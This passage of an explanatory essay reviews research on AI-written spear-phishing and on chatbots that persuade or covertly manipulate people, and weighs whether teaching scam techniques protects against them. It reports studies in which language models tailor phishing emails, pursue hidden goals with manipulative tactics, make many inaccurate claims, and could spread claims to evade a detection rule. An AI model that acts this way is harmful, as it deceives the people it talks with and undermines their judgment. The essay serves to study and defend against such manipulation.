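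If reminders are what help, that is partly good news, because a general reminder to be careful doesn't go out of date when attackers change tactics. But its effect wears off. Lain and colleagues cite earlier work estimating that the effect of a phishing exercise lasts around 10 to 30 days. A reminder also gives Margaret no way to tell the real Dan from the fake one. Training in the general techniques behind scams is meant to carry over to new ones, but the trials above did not test it.

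### Which warning signs does AI remove?

Spelling mistakes, awkward phrasing and greetings such as "Dear customer" were signs that the sender wrote badly or had no time to personalize each message. A language model removes both limits. AI can also make an unfamiliar caller sound familiar. The FBI's April 2026 summary of internet crime, reprinted in the Banner Press, mentions cloned voices and believable videos of victims' loved ones.

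Other signs reflect what the scammer needs from the victim. He still has to collect the money, so he may ask for gift cards, cryptocurrency or a transfer to a new account. He may ask for secrecy because a friend or bank clerk could recognise the scam, and he may set a deadline because a victim with more time might check. AI doesn't change these needs, but not all of them produce visible signs. The fake Dan, for example, told Margaret to pay whenever it suited her. An unusual payment method is harder for a scammer to give up, but it is a useful sign only when the message asks for a payment, and the ten hospital emails asked only for a click.

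Some official advice has changed to reflect this. Stop! Think Fraud's *How to spot a phishing email*, from a UK government campaign, begins its checklist by saying that AI is making fake emails more convincing. It still lists emails that don't use the recipient's name, and it still lists spelling mistakes, though with a note that phishing emails are becoming more sophisticated. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes bad spelling and odd-looking design as things that used to make scams easier to spot, and CISA has made a similar correction in the United States. The FBI now urges people to "Take a Beat", which means resisting pressure to act quickly and assessing the situation before handing over money or information. The FTC's four Ps didn't need this correction, since none of them concerns writing style.

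An outdated warning sign on a checklist can mislead people. Someone who has learned that scammers don't know her name may relax when an email uses it. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) provides some evidence for this. In the study, people rated 35 AI-written spear-phishing emails, meaning phishing emails tailored to a particular person. The more personalised an email seemed, the less suspicious people tended to find it, with a correlation of −0.49. Participants were giving opinions in a study, not deciding how to respond to real emails, but personal details seem to reassure readers even though a program can now collect them.

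### Experiments with AI-written phishing

In the first section, the criminal had to find out that Margaret owed Dan money. For *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built a program to do that kind of research. It searched the web for information about each target, compiled a profile, and wrote an email based on it. The profiles were accurate in 88% of cases.

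Heiding and colleagues tested the emails on 101 people. Ordinary phishing emails got clicks from 12% of recipients, while tailored emails by human experts and the program's emails each got clicks from 54%. When a person could step in to correct the program, the figure was 56%. With so few people in each group, a small difference between the experts and the program could easily have gone unnoticed. The participants had also given the researchers their affiliation and field of work and signed up for what the researchers called targeted marketing emails, so they had more reason than most people to open a tailored message from a stranger.

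Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on 7,741 staff at a German university. These staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming and had received links to training material a week before it began. AI-written emails tailored to each person got clicks from 10.0% of recipients, compared with 3.7% for a single AI-written email sent to everyone and 4.1% for a standard password-reset email written by people. A senior researcher also wrote tailored emails to 100 people, spending seven minutes on each person, and 24.2% clicked.

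Better wording therefore seems to explain little of AI's advantage, though the test doesn't show how much spelling mistakes matter, because the human-written email came from the university's own training exercises and was probably competently written too. Tailoring made more difference, but perhaps less than the full gap between 3.7% and 10.0%. Only staff with information about them online could receive tailored emails. When similar staff received untailored ones, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked, depending on the email and on how much information researchers had found about them.

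More information about a target didn't always help the attacker. People with the most material online were the least likely to click on a tailored email. Czybik and colleagues found that, given a long profile, the AI tended to rephrase the details and drift away from them, which made the email less specific.

The university ran two earlier exercises in 2024 with password-reset emails, and 5.3% and 7.0% of recipients clicked. Only 4.1% clicked on the similar email this time. Czybik and colleagues suggest that staff were getting better at spotting standard phishing emails, while AI-tailored ones present a new problem. That would fit the worry that people learn to recognise a particular test, but the comparison is weak because the earlier exercises went to different parts of the staff, and holidays or unused accounts could also have lowered the 4.1% figure.

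The most worrying result may be that each tailored email took only about 45 seconds and less than three cents to produce. Few people are still safe just because researching them isn't worth an attacker's time and money. Czybik and colleagues used small models run on their own computer, and Heiding and colleagues mainly used models from 2024. Attackers now have much stronger models, so both sets of results probably underestimate what AI can do today.

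Software didn't reliably catch the emails either. In a test, the university's commercial filters flagged one of 3,949. In the study by Heiding and colleagues, a language model asked to look for suspicious emails classified 381 emails with 97% accuracy and no false alarms, but nobody had rewritten those emails to get past the model.

### How much money does AI-related fraud take?

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) was the bureau's first annual report on internet crime to include a section on AI. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, more than 22,000 complaints in 2025 mentioned AI, and they reported $893 million in losses, including $632 million from investment scams. These AI-related losses were only about 4% of the $20.9 billion that AARP cites for all reported internet crime losses.

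The FBI said its AI figures could be too low. They include only cases where the victim knew or suspected that the scammer used AI, and victims can't tell from a fluent email who or what wrote it. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) relays an estimate of $6.3 billion from the Consumer Federation of America, about seven times the FBI's figure for AI. The federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times what people reported, so its AI estimate appears to correct for victims who don't complain, but not for those who complain without realising that AI was involved.

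Neither figure shows how much AI added to the losses. A scammer who used a chatbot to write his messages might have stolen as much without it.

### Why would a scammer keep an obvious red flag?

Some scam emails contain warning signs that their senders could easily remove. The best-known example is the stranger who says he is in Nigeria and has a fortune to share. Herley argued in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* that leaving such signs in can be profitable. The scammer risks wasting effort on people who look like victims but will never pay. Sending the first email takes him almost no effort, but drawing people in takes a lot, as the psychologist Daniel Simons explained in WNYC Studios' *Why Nigerian Email Scams Work*. An absurd story puts off sceptical people before the scammer has wasted time on them.

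Answering everyone who replies is profitable only if

share of repliers who will pay × gain from each victim > cost of one correspondence

Suppose a scammer makes £2,000 from each victim and spends £40 worth of time on each person who replies. A believable email brings in 1,000 replies, and 10 of those people eventually pay, so he takes in £20,000 but spends £40,000 worth of time. An absurd email brings in only 100 replies, but 8 of those people pay, so he takes in £16,000 and spends £4,000 worth of time. The absurd email gets him two fewer victims but makes a £12,000 profit instead of a £20,000 loss.

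Now suppose an AI handles each correspondence for 10p. The believable email makes the scammer £19,900 and the absurd one £15,990, so he no longer has reason to put off sceptics. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. Their estimate covers phishing emails, not months of conversation, so it supports the general point about costs but doesn't directly test Herley's argument.

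A scammer who uses AI still has reasons to avoid sceptics. A sceptic might report his account or tell a bank where he wanted the money sent. If a person has to take over from the AI to arrange the payment, that person's time is also limited. The scammer would still want to filter people, but he could do it after the first message, by having the AI talk to everyone and quietly drop those who ask awkward questions. The first message then wouldn't need an obvious red flag.

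Herley's argument models what would be profitable for scammers, and some emails may be clumsy unintentionally. Where the argument applies, it probably still holds for scams in which people talk to the victims, but less so as AI takes over those conversations. Someone who knows to delete any email about a Nigerian fortune is safe from that email, partly because the scammer doesn't want her to answer. Once he can use AI to talk to her for pennies, he has a reason to send her something more believable.

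## Does learning the techniques behind scams protect people against new ones?

Scammers can change their scripts much faster than people change their habits of trust. A text about an unpaid road toll and a call from a fake fraud department tell different stories, but both rely on the victim's trust in a familiar organisation. Someone who has learned to notice when a stranger claims an organisation's authority might also resist a scam that doesn't exist yet. This is the strongest argument for teaching people a taxonomy of techniques instead of a list of current scams.

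### Why techniques might outlast scripts

The techniques seem to be old. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) traces attempts to classify them back to Aristotle's *Rhetoric* and argues that the core mechanisms of persuasion have stayed largely the same.

A short list of techniques can also cover many scams. A scammer can combine six techniques in 63 ways, and each combination could fit hundreds of stories. Someone who can spot each technique separately may recognize a scam that combines them in a way they haven't seen before.

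The argument for teaching techniques also applies to scammers who know what people have been taught. A scammer who learns that people have become wary of road-toll texts can switch to texts about parcels the same day. He has a harder job if people have become wary of authority, urgency, flattery and appeals to emotion, because he still has to give his target some reason to pay. He may find one, but it might work on fewer people or take more research.

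All this assumes that the list covers most of the weaknesses a scammer could use, that people will recognise a technique in an unfamiliar setting, and that recognising it will change what they do.

### How inoculation works

Most training in manipulation techniques uses inoculation, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. The trainer warns people that someone will try to change their minds, then shows them a weakened attack and its refutation. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) explains that the warning makes people realise their belief is vulnerable, and the refutation prepares them to argue back. McGuire found that this protected people better than giving them more reasons for what they already believed.

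McGuire worked with "cultural truisms", beliefs so widely shared that people rarely have to defend them. According to 1619 Education, he thought inoculation worked only on beliefs that nobody had challenged. Sander van der Linden, a psychologist who later applied the idea to online misinformation, argued that it could also help people who had already seen the false claims. That matters for fraud because nearly all adults have received a scam message.

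Komissarov cites a 2010 meta-analysis of inoculation studies in which Banas and Rains found "umbrella protection", meaning that people also resisted arguments the training hadn't covered. Suppose a dentist tells a class that some people say brushing wears teeth away, and then refutes this. With umbrella protection, the class would also be better at resisting a claim that toothpaste is poisonous.

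This is real transfer, but both claims attack the same belief. Margaret has no belief about Dan's bank account to defend until the text arrives. To protect people like her, researchers had to go further and inoculate them against techniques, which *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* calls "broad-spectrum immunity". In the online game *Bad News*, players spread their own misinformation using six common techniques, such as conspiratorial reasoning. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos about techniques such as emotional language, described in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022). About 5.4 million YouTube users saw videos from this project as advertisements, which cost around five cents a view. Viewers became better at identifying manipulative content.

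The evidence for umbrella protection doesn't show that someone who learns about emotional language will also notice a false choice between two options. Showing that would require a separate test.

### A game about scams

Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025), in *ShieldUp!*, applied inoculation to fraud in India. They argued that training in specific scenarios soon goes out of date, and built a mobile game that teaches six techniques:

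- social proof, such as fake testimonials
- appeals to authority, such as posing as a bank official
- foot in the door, which starts with a small request and works up to a large one
- urgency and scarcity
- appeals to emotions such as fear, excitement and greed
- norm activation, which plays on people's sense of what they ought to do

The fake Dan's text arguably uses norm activation, because Margaret feels that she should pay what she owes. So does every honest bill.

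The researchers randomly divided 3,000 participants into three groups. One group played the game for about 15 minutes, far longer than most staff spent on the training pages in the UC San Diego Health trial. Another watched awareness videos and read safety tips, and the third played an unrelated dinosaur game. Before and after, everyone took a test of ten interactive mock-ups, five of scams and five of genuine offers. For each one, they said whether it was a scam, how confident they were, and how likely they would be to continue. The researchers retested the first two groups 21 days later.

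People who played the scam game became better at identifying scams than either of the other groups, and the improvement was still there after 21 days. Roy and colleagues describe the effect as moderate compared with the dinosaur game. Both the scam game and the awareness material also made people more suspicious of some genuine offers, such as cashback rewards and shopping discounts, but this suspicion had worn off by the retest. This suggests the game did more than make people suspicious, because otherwise their improvement at identifying scams should have worn off too. However, the researchers didn't retest the dinosaur group, so some of the lasting improvement could have come from practice with the test.

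The trial doesn't measure protection against techniques outside the training. The researchers drew on the same 31 victims' stories, collected from news reports, watchdogs and social media, for both the game and the test. They also reused the first test's storylines in the second, with only cosmetic changes. Players may have learned to recognise techniques anywhere, or the scams in the test may have resembled the ones they had just played. The awareness videos came from government agencies, news channels and technology companies, so the game may have outperformed them partly because it matched the test more closely. Like other collections of reported cases, the 31 stories probably left out techniques that victims don't notice.

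### Better judgment or more suspicion?

People can catch more scams by getting better at telling them from honest messages, or just by calling more things scams. Researchers separate the two with signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War. It uses the hit rate, which is the share of false items that people flag, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of true items that they flag:

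discrimination = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. Suppose that before training, people flag 60% of false headlines and 20% of true ones, which gives a discrimination score of 1.1. If they flag 80% of false headlines and 40% of true ones after training, the score is still 1.1, so they have only become more suspicious. If they flag 80% of false headlines and still only 20% of true ones, the score rises to 1.7.

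As Stafford recounts in *Helping people spot misinformation*, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier inoculation studies in 2023 and found that inoculation made people more suspicious but no better at telling misinformation from reliable information. Another team got the same result from new data a year later. But when Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, they found that both games and videos improved people's ability to tell the two apart without making them more suspicious overall.

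Stafford became more confident that inoculation works, but kept some doubt because all 33 experiments came from one extended research group. If the group's false headlines shared an obvious sign that real misinformation lacks, people could learn to spot that sign, and more experiments with similar headlines wouldn't reveal the problem. He stressed that he didn't know of any such flaw.

Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues came close to testing this worry in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (2024). In five studies with 7,286 participants, they used headlines based on actual news, both true and false, and varied whether each headline was emotionally manipulative. Inoculation helped participants recognise emotional manipulation, but it did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. They improved at that only when the researchers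 also prompted them to think about accuracy, and they improved because they believed more of the true headlines.

A true report of a disaster can use emotional language, so the technique doesn't prove that a claim is false. But if every false item in a test uses the technique that people have just learned about, they can pick out the false items by spotting the technique. When Pennycook and colleagues removed this link between technique and falsehood, inoculation alone no longer helped people judge what was true. A scammer who has read the training material can also remove the link, by telling the same lie without the technique. I don't think the two sets of results contradict each other, but they leave open how often real misinformation shows the signs that people learn to spot.

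The accuracy prompt didn't name any technique, and neither did the general reminders that seemed to produce most of the benefit in Lain and colleagues' phishing study.

### How quickly does the training wear off?

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, ran five experiments with 11,759 participants. In the first, people read a text that prepared them for a misleading petition about climate change. In the second, they played *Bad News*. These are the differences between trained and untrained people, in standard deviations:

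| Training | Same day | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about one false claim | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game about six techniques | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | not significant |

The game experiment was smaller, so it could more easily have missed a weak remaining effect. The researchers found that videos could still work after a month, and a video about emotional language also teaches a general technique, so these results don't show that general lessons fade faster than specific ones.

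How much people remembered of the training best predicted how long it protected them. On day 29, those who had read the text a second time, after eight days, had an advantage of 0.48 over untrained people, compared with 0.28 for those who had read it once, although the difference between the two was not significant. Repeated tests may also help. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an earlier study in which the benefits of a misinformation game wore off within two months, but lasted three months when the researchers kept testing people.

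When people forget their training within a few weeks, a scammer who sends texts all year doesn't have to find a way around it, because some of the texts will arrive after people have forgotten it.

### Labels that appear when people need them

Software could make up for forgetting by naming techniques as people read. In *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense*, Hoferer, Sprenkamp and colleagues (2025) gave some of their 506 participants a browser tool that highlighted 14 propaganda techniques in a news article. People scored higher on measures of critical thinking while they had the tool. When they read another article without it, they did no better than people who had never used it, and a week later there was still no consistent benefit. The tool also made people feel more aware of propaganda without making them significantly better at identifying it.

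Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tried live warnings in conversations with an AI. They put a cartoon dog next to the chat window, and a second AI model made it bark when it detected one of five behaviours: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human feelings or memories, slipping in a topic the user hadn't raised, or giving harmful advice. They had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot, which had instructions to manipulate them in 10 of its 28 replies. Each of the five groups had 30 people:

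| Protection | Manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the five behaviours beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Live warning | 53.7% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the plain live warning was significantly better than no protection. In one choice between two hotels, half of the unprotected group picked the more expensive, lower-rated one that the chatbot favoured, compared with 13% of people who got the plain warning. The briefings may have helped too, since the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

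Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the scripted manipulations. The live warnings made people less likely to follow the chatbot's suggestions without making them more likely to flag its messages. Participants flagged the chatbot's claims to have human feelings or memories more often than anything else, but still followed 73% of the suggestions that came with them. A course that teaches people to name techniques might therefore improve their quiz scores more than their resistance to manipulation.

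The dog also raised many false alarms. In the group with the plain warning, it barked at nearly nine of the 10 manipulative replies and about four of the 18 neutral ones, so almost a third of its warnings were about replies meant to be neutral. Some of those replies could have been manipulative by accident, but when two of the researchers checked a sample, each found manipulation in only 2% of the neutral replies. The percentages in the table cover only choices that followed a manipulative reply, so they don't show whether the dog put people off good advice.

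This test used known techniques, in wording close to what the defense was told to look for. The chatbot was told to favour a brand by describing one option in two or three warm sentences and the other in exactly one plain sentence. The model behind the dog was told to look for several sentences about one option and one about the other.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports a larger effect. Its 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice on subjects such as managing money, while the chatbot secretly pushed them towards a harmful view. For 238 of them, an interface labelled the manipulative replies, and they could click to see which technique the chatbot had used and what it might be trying to achieve. On a scale from 0 to 100, people without the labels moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's view, and people with them moved 3.3.

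The labels were so good because the interface took them from a plan the chatbot had to write before each reply, naming any technique it was about to use. A real manipulator would not disclose its techniques this way. The researchers also tried to label replies from the text alone, but gave up. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies, their kappa with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49, and a language model's kappa with them was 0.01 to 0.11. In the *AI Watchdog* study, two people who checked for five fairly blatant behaviours had reached 0.78.

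The technique labels may not account for the whole effect, either. The interface also displayed a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative, along with its possible motives, which would put most people on their guard even if they had never heard of the techniques. Since every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, the experiment couldn't measure how often such an interface would make people distrust an honest one.

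### How far does the protection carry over?

The evidence is strongest for known techniques in new wording. People who have learned a technique can recognise it in headlines they haven't seen before, and the scam game may have had a similar effect on unfamiliar scam stories. None of these studies tested messages rewritten to get past people who had taken the training.

There is much less evidence about new amounts or combinations of known techniques. The two chatbot experiments used whole conversations with several techniques in each, but the clear benefit in both came from software that warned people during the conversation. The briefings in the *AI Watchdog* study were closer to ordinary training, and their effect was uncertain. People who learn a label such as "flattery" also don't learn from it how much flattery is too much, and the label doesn't help them against a chatbot that persuades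 by sheer volume of information.

These studies provide no direct evidence of protection for weaknesses that aren't on the list. The scam game's test came from the same stories as the game, and both chatbot interfaces looked for the techniques the researchers had told the chatbot to use. Komissarov proposes letting people experience small failures in a course to inoculate them against the ways AI can mislead them, but he says the idea is empirically untested.

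### The missing experiment

Researchers could test transfer by teaching people some families of techniques and testing them on others. With the six techniques in the scam game, they could teach each participant three, chosen at random, so that about half the participants learned each technique. Everyone would then take the same test on all six. The test would need new stories, written by people who hadn't seen the training, and honest messages that used the same techniques, such as a tax office's notice of a real deadline.

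For each technique, the researchers could compare people who had learned about it with people who had learned about others. A further group would get only a general reminder to be careful, and its scores would be the baseline:

transfer = gain on techniques not taught ÷ gain on techniques taught

Suppose the baseline discrimination score is 1.0, and training raises it to 1.6 for the techniques it covered and 1.1 for others. The gains are 0.6 and 0.1, so the ratio is about a sixth, meaning that about a sixth of the benefit carries over. A ratio near 1 would support the argument from stable human weaknesses, because the training would have taught people something general that a reminder doesn't. A ratio near 0 would mean the training protects people only against the techniques it named. The ratio could be negative if people became less careful with messages that lacked the signs they had learned.

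The test would be fair only if the families of tactics were different enough. Someone who has learned about urgency already knows most of what there is to know about scarcity, so the researchers should teach both or neither. They should also repeat the test a month later, since people might remember general knowledge for longer or shorter than they remember examples.

A tougher version of the experiment would add adaptive attackers by showing some of the writers the training material and paying them for every trained participant they fooled. If those writers did no better than writers who hadn't seen the material, a police force could publish its list of techniques without worrying much about scammers reading it.

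## Would a list of tactics catch the way AI persuades best?

Lists of manipulation tactics mostly describe pressure, flattery, false authority and appeals to emotion. In the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far, however, chatbots changed people's political opinions most by giving them a large number of factual claims. A list could include that tactic, but good teachers use it too, so its presence wouldn't distinguish manipulation from teaching.

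### Eight ways of arguing

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that tried to persuade them of a particular view, and then rated the statement again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

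The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions at random. The basic one told it only to be as persuasive as it could. The others named a strategy:

- information, which means giving plenty of facts and evidence
- storytelling
- norms, which means showing that other people agree
- moral reframing, which ties the position to the listener's own values
- deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before offering any argument
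- debate, a mixture of devices from speeches in Parliament
- "mega", which describes all of these and lets the model choose

Models moved people 8.3 points with the basic instruction and 10.6 points, or 27% more, with the information instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction, although both come from research on how people persuade each other. Tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than a point. In the phishing experiments, by contrast, tailored emails got far more clicks, which suggests that what gets someone to open a message may differ from what changes their mind.

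Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation its information density. Strategies that produced denser conversations tended to persuade more, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. The correlation was 0.76, but with only eight strategies to compare, the true value could lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99. Persuasion and the number of claims also rose together when the researchers used a second model to pick the reply it predicted would be most persuasive.

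Many of the extra claims were false. Across all the experiments, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of claims as more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, the share was 62% with the information instruction and 78% with the others. The falsehoods may have been a by-product of producing so many claims. Telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

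### How sure is the link with facts?

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in elections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, they examined the strategies that models used when arguing for candidates in three countries, and concluded that the models relied more on relevant facts and evidence than on sophisticated psychological techniques.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) reused the information instruction with newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and got a different result. Averaged over four models, the instruction did about as well as a plain request to persuade. It seemed to help Claude and Grok slightly, but GPT-4.1 raised support for its side by 12.7 percentage points with the instruction and 17.1 without it.

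The instruction to pack in facts may have added little on average because newer models already do this without being told. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) offers some support, reporting that a newer chatbot made 2.01 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 experiments, although both used the same persuasion prompt. This would not explain why the instruction made GPT-4.1 worse.

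Chen and colleagues also point out that researchers who choose strategies in advance can miss what a model does without being told to. The eight instructions were themselves a short taxonomy of tactics. Information beat the seven alternatives, but an untested ninth approach might have beaten it.

### AI against champion debaters

If AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it gives, a person who argues with facts should still lose to an AI that can produce more of them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. They matched 6,923 people with either an AI or a human persuader and didn't tell them which they had.

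The researchers tried to make the human side as strong as possible. They held a tournament among 1,154 online workers and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid each of them for about eight hours of research, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters came back for coaching, where they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations.

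| Human persuaders | AI's lead on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters against a slowed AI | 0.0 |

For the last comparison, the researchers limited the AI to the human debaters' message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken a minute and a half over each, while the AI had written 294 words and replied in less than a second. Under these limits, the AI's lead disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. People also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. Those two ratings fell by nearly twice as much as their rating of how well they felt it understood them.

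The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. The number of claims doesn't seem to explain everything either. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 54%, or about 1.6 claims, which implies they made only four or five per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. Each of the debaters' claims must have been more persuasive on average, or they must have done something else well.

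In most of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied more on facts, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points.

### What would a list of red flags have caught?

Few of the warning signs in earlier sections apply to a conversation like this. The AI doesn't need to set a deadline, claim to be a bank or ask for secrecy. A longer taxonomy might nominally cover it, since the one by Zeng and colleagues includes "logical appeal" among its 40 techniques. But the label doesn't measure how much the AI uses that tactic, which is the only new thing about it.

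*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a list directly. In its experiments, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India did exercises on public policy, investments or food supplements. Some read cards that favoured one side. Others talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. In one version, the researchers told the model to pursue that goal with manipulative tactics from a list of eight, including fear, guilt, false promises and false urgency. In the other, they gave it the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

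In the policy conversations, an automated judge found at least one listed tactic in 30.3% of replies from the first version and 8.8% of replies from the second. Yet both versions changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. A filter that blocked every reply containing a listed tactic would have let through more than 90% of the second version's replies.

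Some of the listed tactics may even have made the model less persuasive. People were less likely to move towards the model's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear when it was already failing to persuade. In the health exercise, by contrast, the version instructed to manipulate made more people switch sides, and in the investment exercise it did more to strengthen views people already held. Listed tactics can therefore add to the considerable influence an AI can have without them.

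### How many honest messages would a rule flag?

Adding an unusually dense stream of facts to the list of warning signs could flag honest advice too. Suppose Margaret asks a chatbot whether to replace her gas boiler with a heat pump. A manufacturer has secretly paid to have the chatbot recommend its heat pump, and the answer contains 15 factual claims about prices, grants, noise and running costs. An honest heating engineer who wrote her a careful reply might include just as many.

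The number of false alarms depends on how common manipulation is:

honest messages flagged per manipulative one = (honest messages × share flagged) ÷ (manipulative messages × share flagged)

Suppose people receive 100,000 long answers from chatbots and 100 of them are manipulative. A rule that flags any answer with more than ten factual claims catches 90 of the manipulative ones. If a fifth of the honest answers also contain more than ten, the rule flags 19,980 of those too, or 222 honest answers for each manipulative one it flags.

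Even a stricter rule that flagged only 2% of honest answers and still caught 60 of the manipulative ones would raise 33 false alarms for each manipulative answer it caught. An AI that knew the rule could also spread its claims over more messages to evade it. And if honest advisers were just as likely as manipulators to write dense answers, the flag would help Margaret no more than picking answers to distrust at random.

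The same arithmetic shows why some red flags work well. Honest messages hardly ever tell people to pay a bill with gift cards. If 30 of the 100 manipulative messages did so and only three of the honest ones, the rule would raise one false alarm for every ten manipulative messages it caught. A rule about density would also work better where manipulation was common. If one answer in ten were manipulative, it would flag only two honest answers for each manipulative one.

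People who learned to distrust dense factual argument would also become warier of doctors' leaflets, encyclopedias and anyone who answered their questions thoroughly. They would have no reason to be more suspicious of a liar who kept things short.

### Is it manipulation at all?

Much of the influence in these experiments may have been legitimate. A chatbot that openly argues for a policy with true and relevant facts is using open persuasion, even if it changes more minds than a champion debater. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew the AI would try to persuade them.

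Whether the volume of claims exploits a weakness depends on why it works. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for the debater results, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each extra claim might add a little to the case. More claims might make it more likely that one of them matters to the listener. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The first two are ordinary ways of learning from evidence, at least when the claims are true. The third is a mental shortcut that a manipulator could exploit with worthless claims.

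Some findings favour the more worrying explanation. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. But opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster, and the AI's effects didn't fade faster than the human persuaders'. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

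### Opinions, donations and fraud

None of these experiments tested whether AI could persuade someone to hand over their savings or join an extremist group. Evidence about changing opinions may be a poor guide to either. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions. The information strategy was among the best at changing what people thought of the petition, but it was the least effective of eight at getting them to sign. It still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for the most effective strategy, which let the model combine all the others.

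The other strategies included stirring up emotion, asking people to imagine regretting inaction, and getting them to agree to small steps before larger ones. Several would fit on a list of scam techniques, so a list might be more useful against an AI trying to get people to act than against one trying to change their opinions. But the strategies differed so little in their effect that an AI could stop using any one of them and lose only a few percentage points.

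Facts about what a donation will do can also help to raise money. In the fourth of the experiments that compared AI with human experts, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7p. An AI instructed to explain what donations achieve increased it by 21p. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. A short-lived effect is still enough for a fraudster, who needs to persuade his victim only until the money arrives.

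The participants were also paid, and their conversations about politics lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few people would talk to a stranger's chatbot for that long. A scammer would first have to get their attention with an ordinary lure, which has the usual red flags. An assistant that people use every day already has their attention.

### Checking the claims instead

A fact-checker doesn't need to know which tactic a persuader is using. If the chatbot tells Margaret that its heat pump qualifies for a £7,500 grant, the fact-checker only has to check whether it does. Fact-checking also avoids most of the false alarms in the example above, because most of an honest engineer's claims would pass.

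The number of claims makes checking them difficult. If Margaret needed two minutes for each, 37 claims would take her 74 minutes. Software can work much faster. For the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate 466,769 claims. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. But the model checked the claims after the conversations, and a tool for Margaret would have to work while she was still reading.

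Developers could also require the persuading model to be truthful. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had chatbots argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and by 4.6 points when it was also instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Part of this reduction came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the conspiracy. The instruction didn't make the model less persuasive when it was assigned to argue against conspiracies. But it protects people only if whoever runs the chatbot wants it to be truthful, and a scammer would leave the instruction out.

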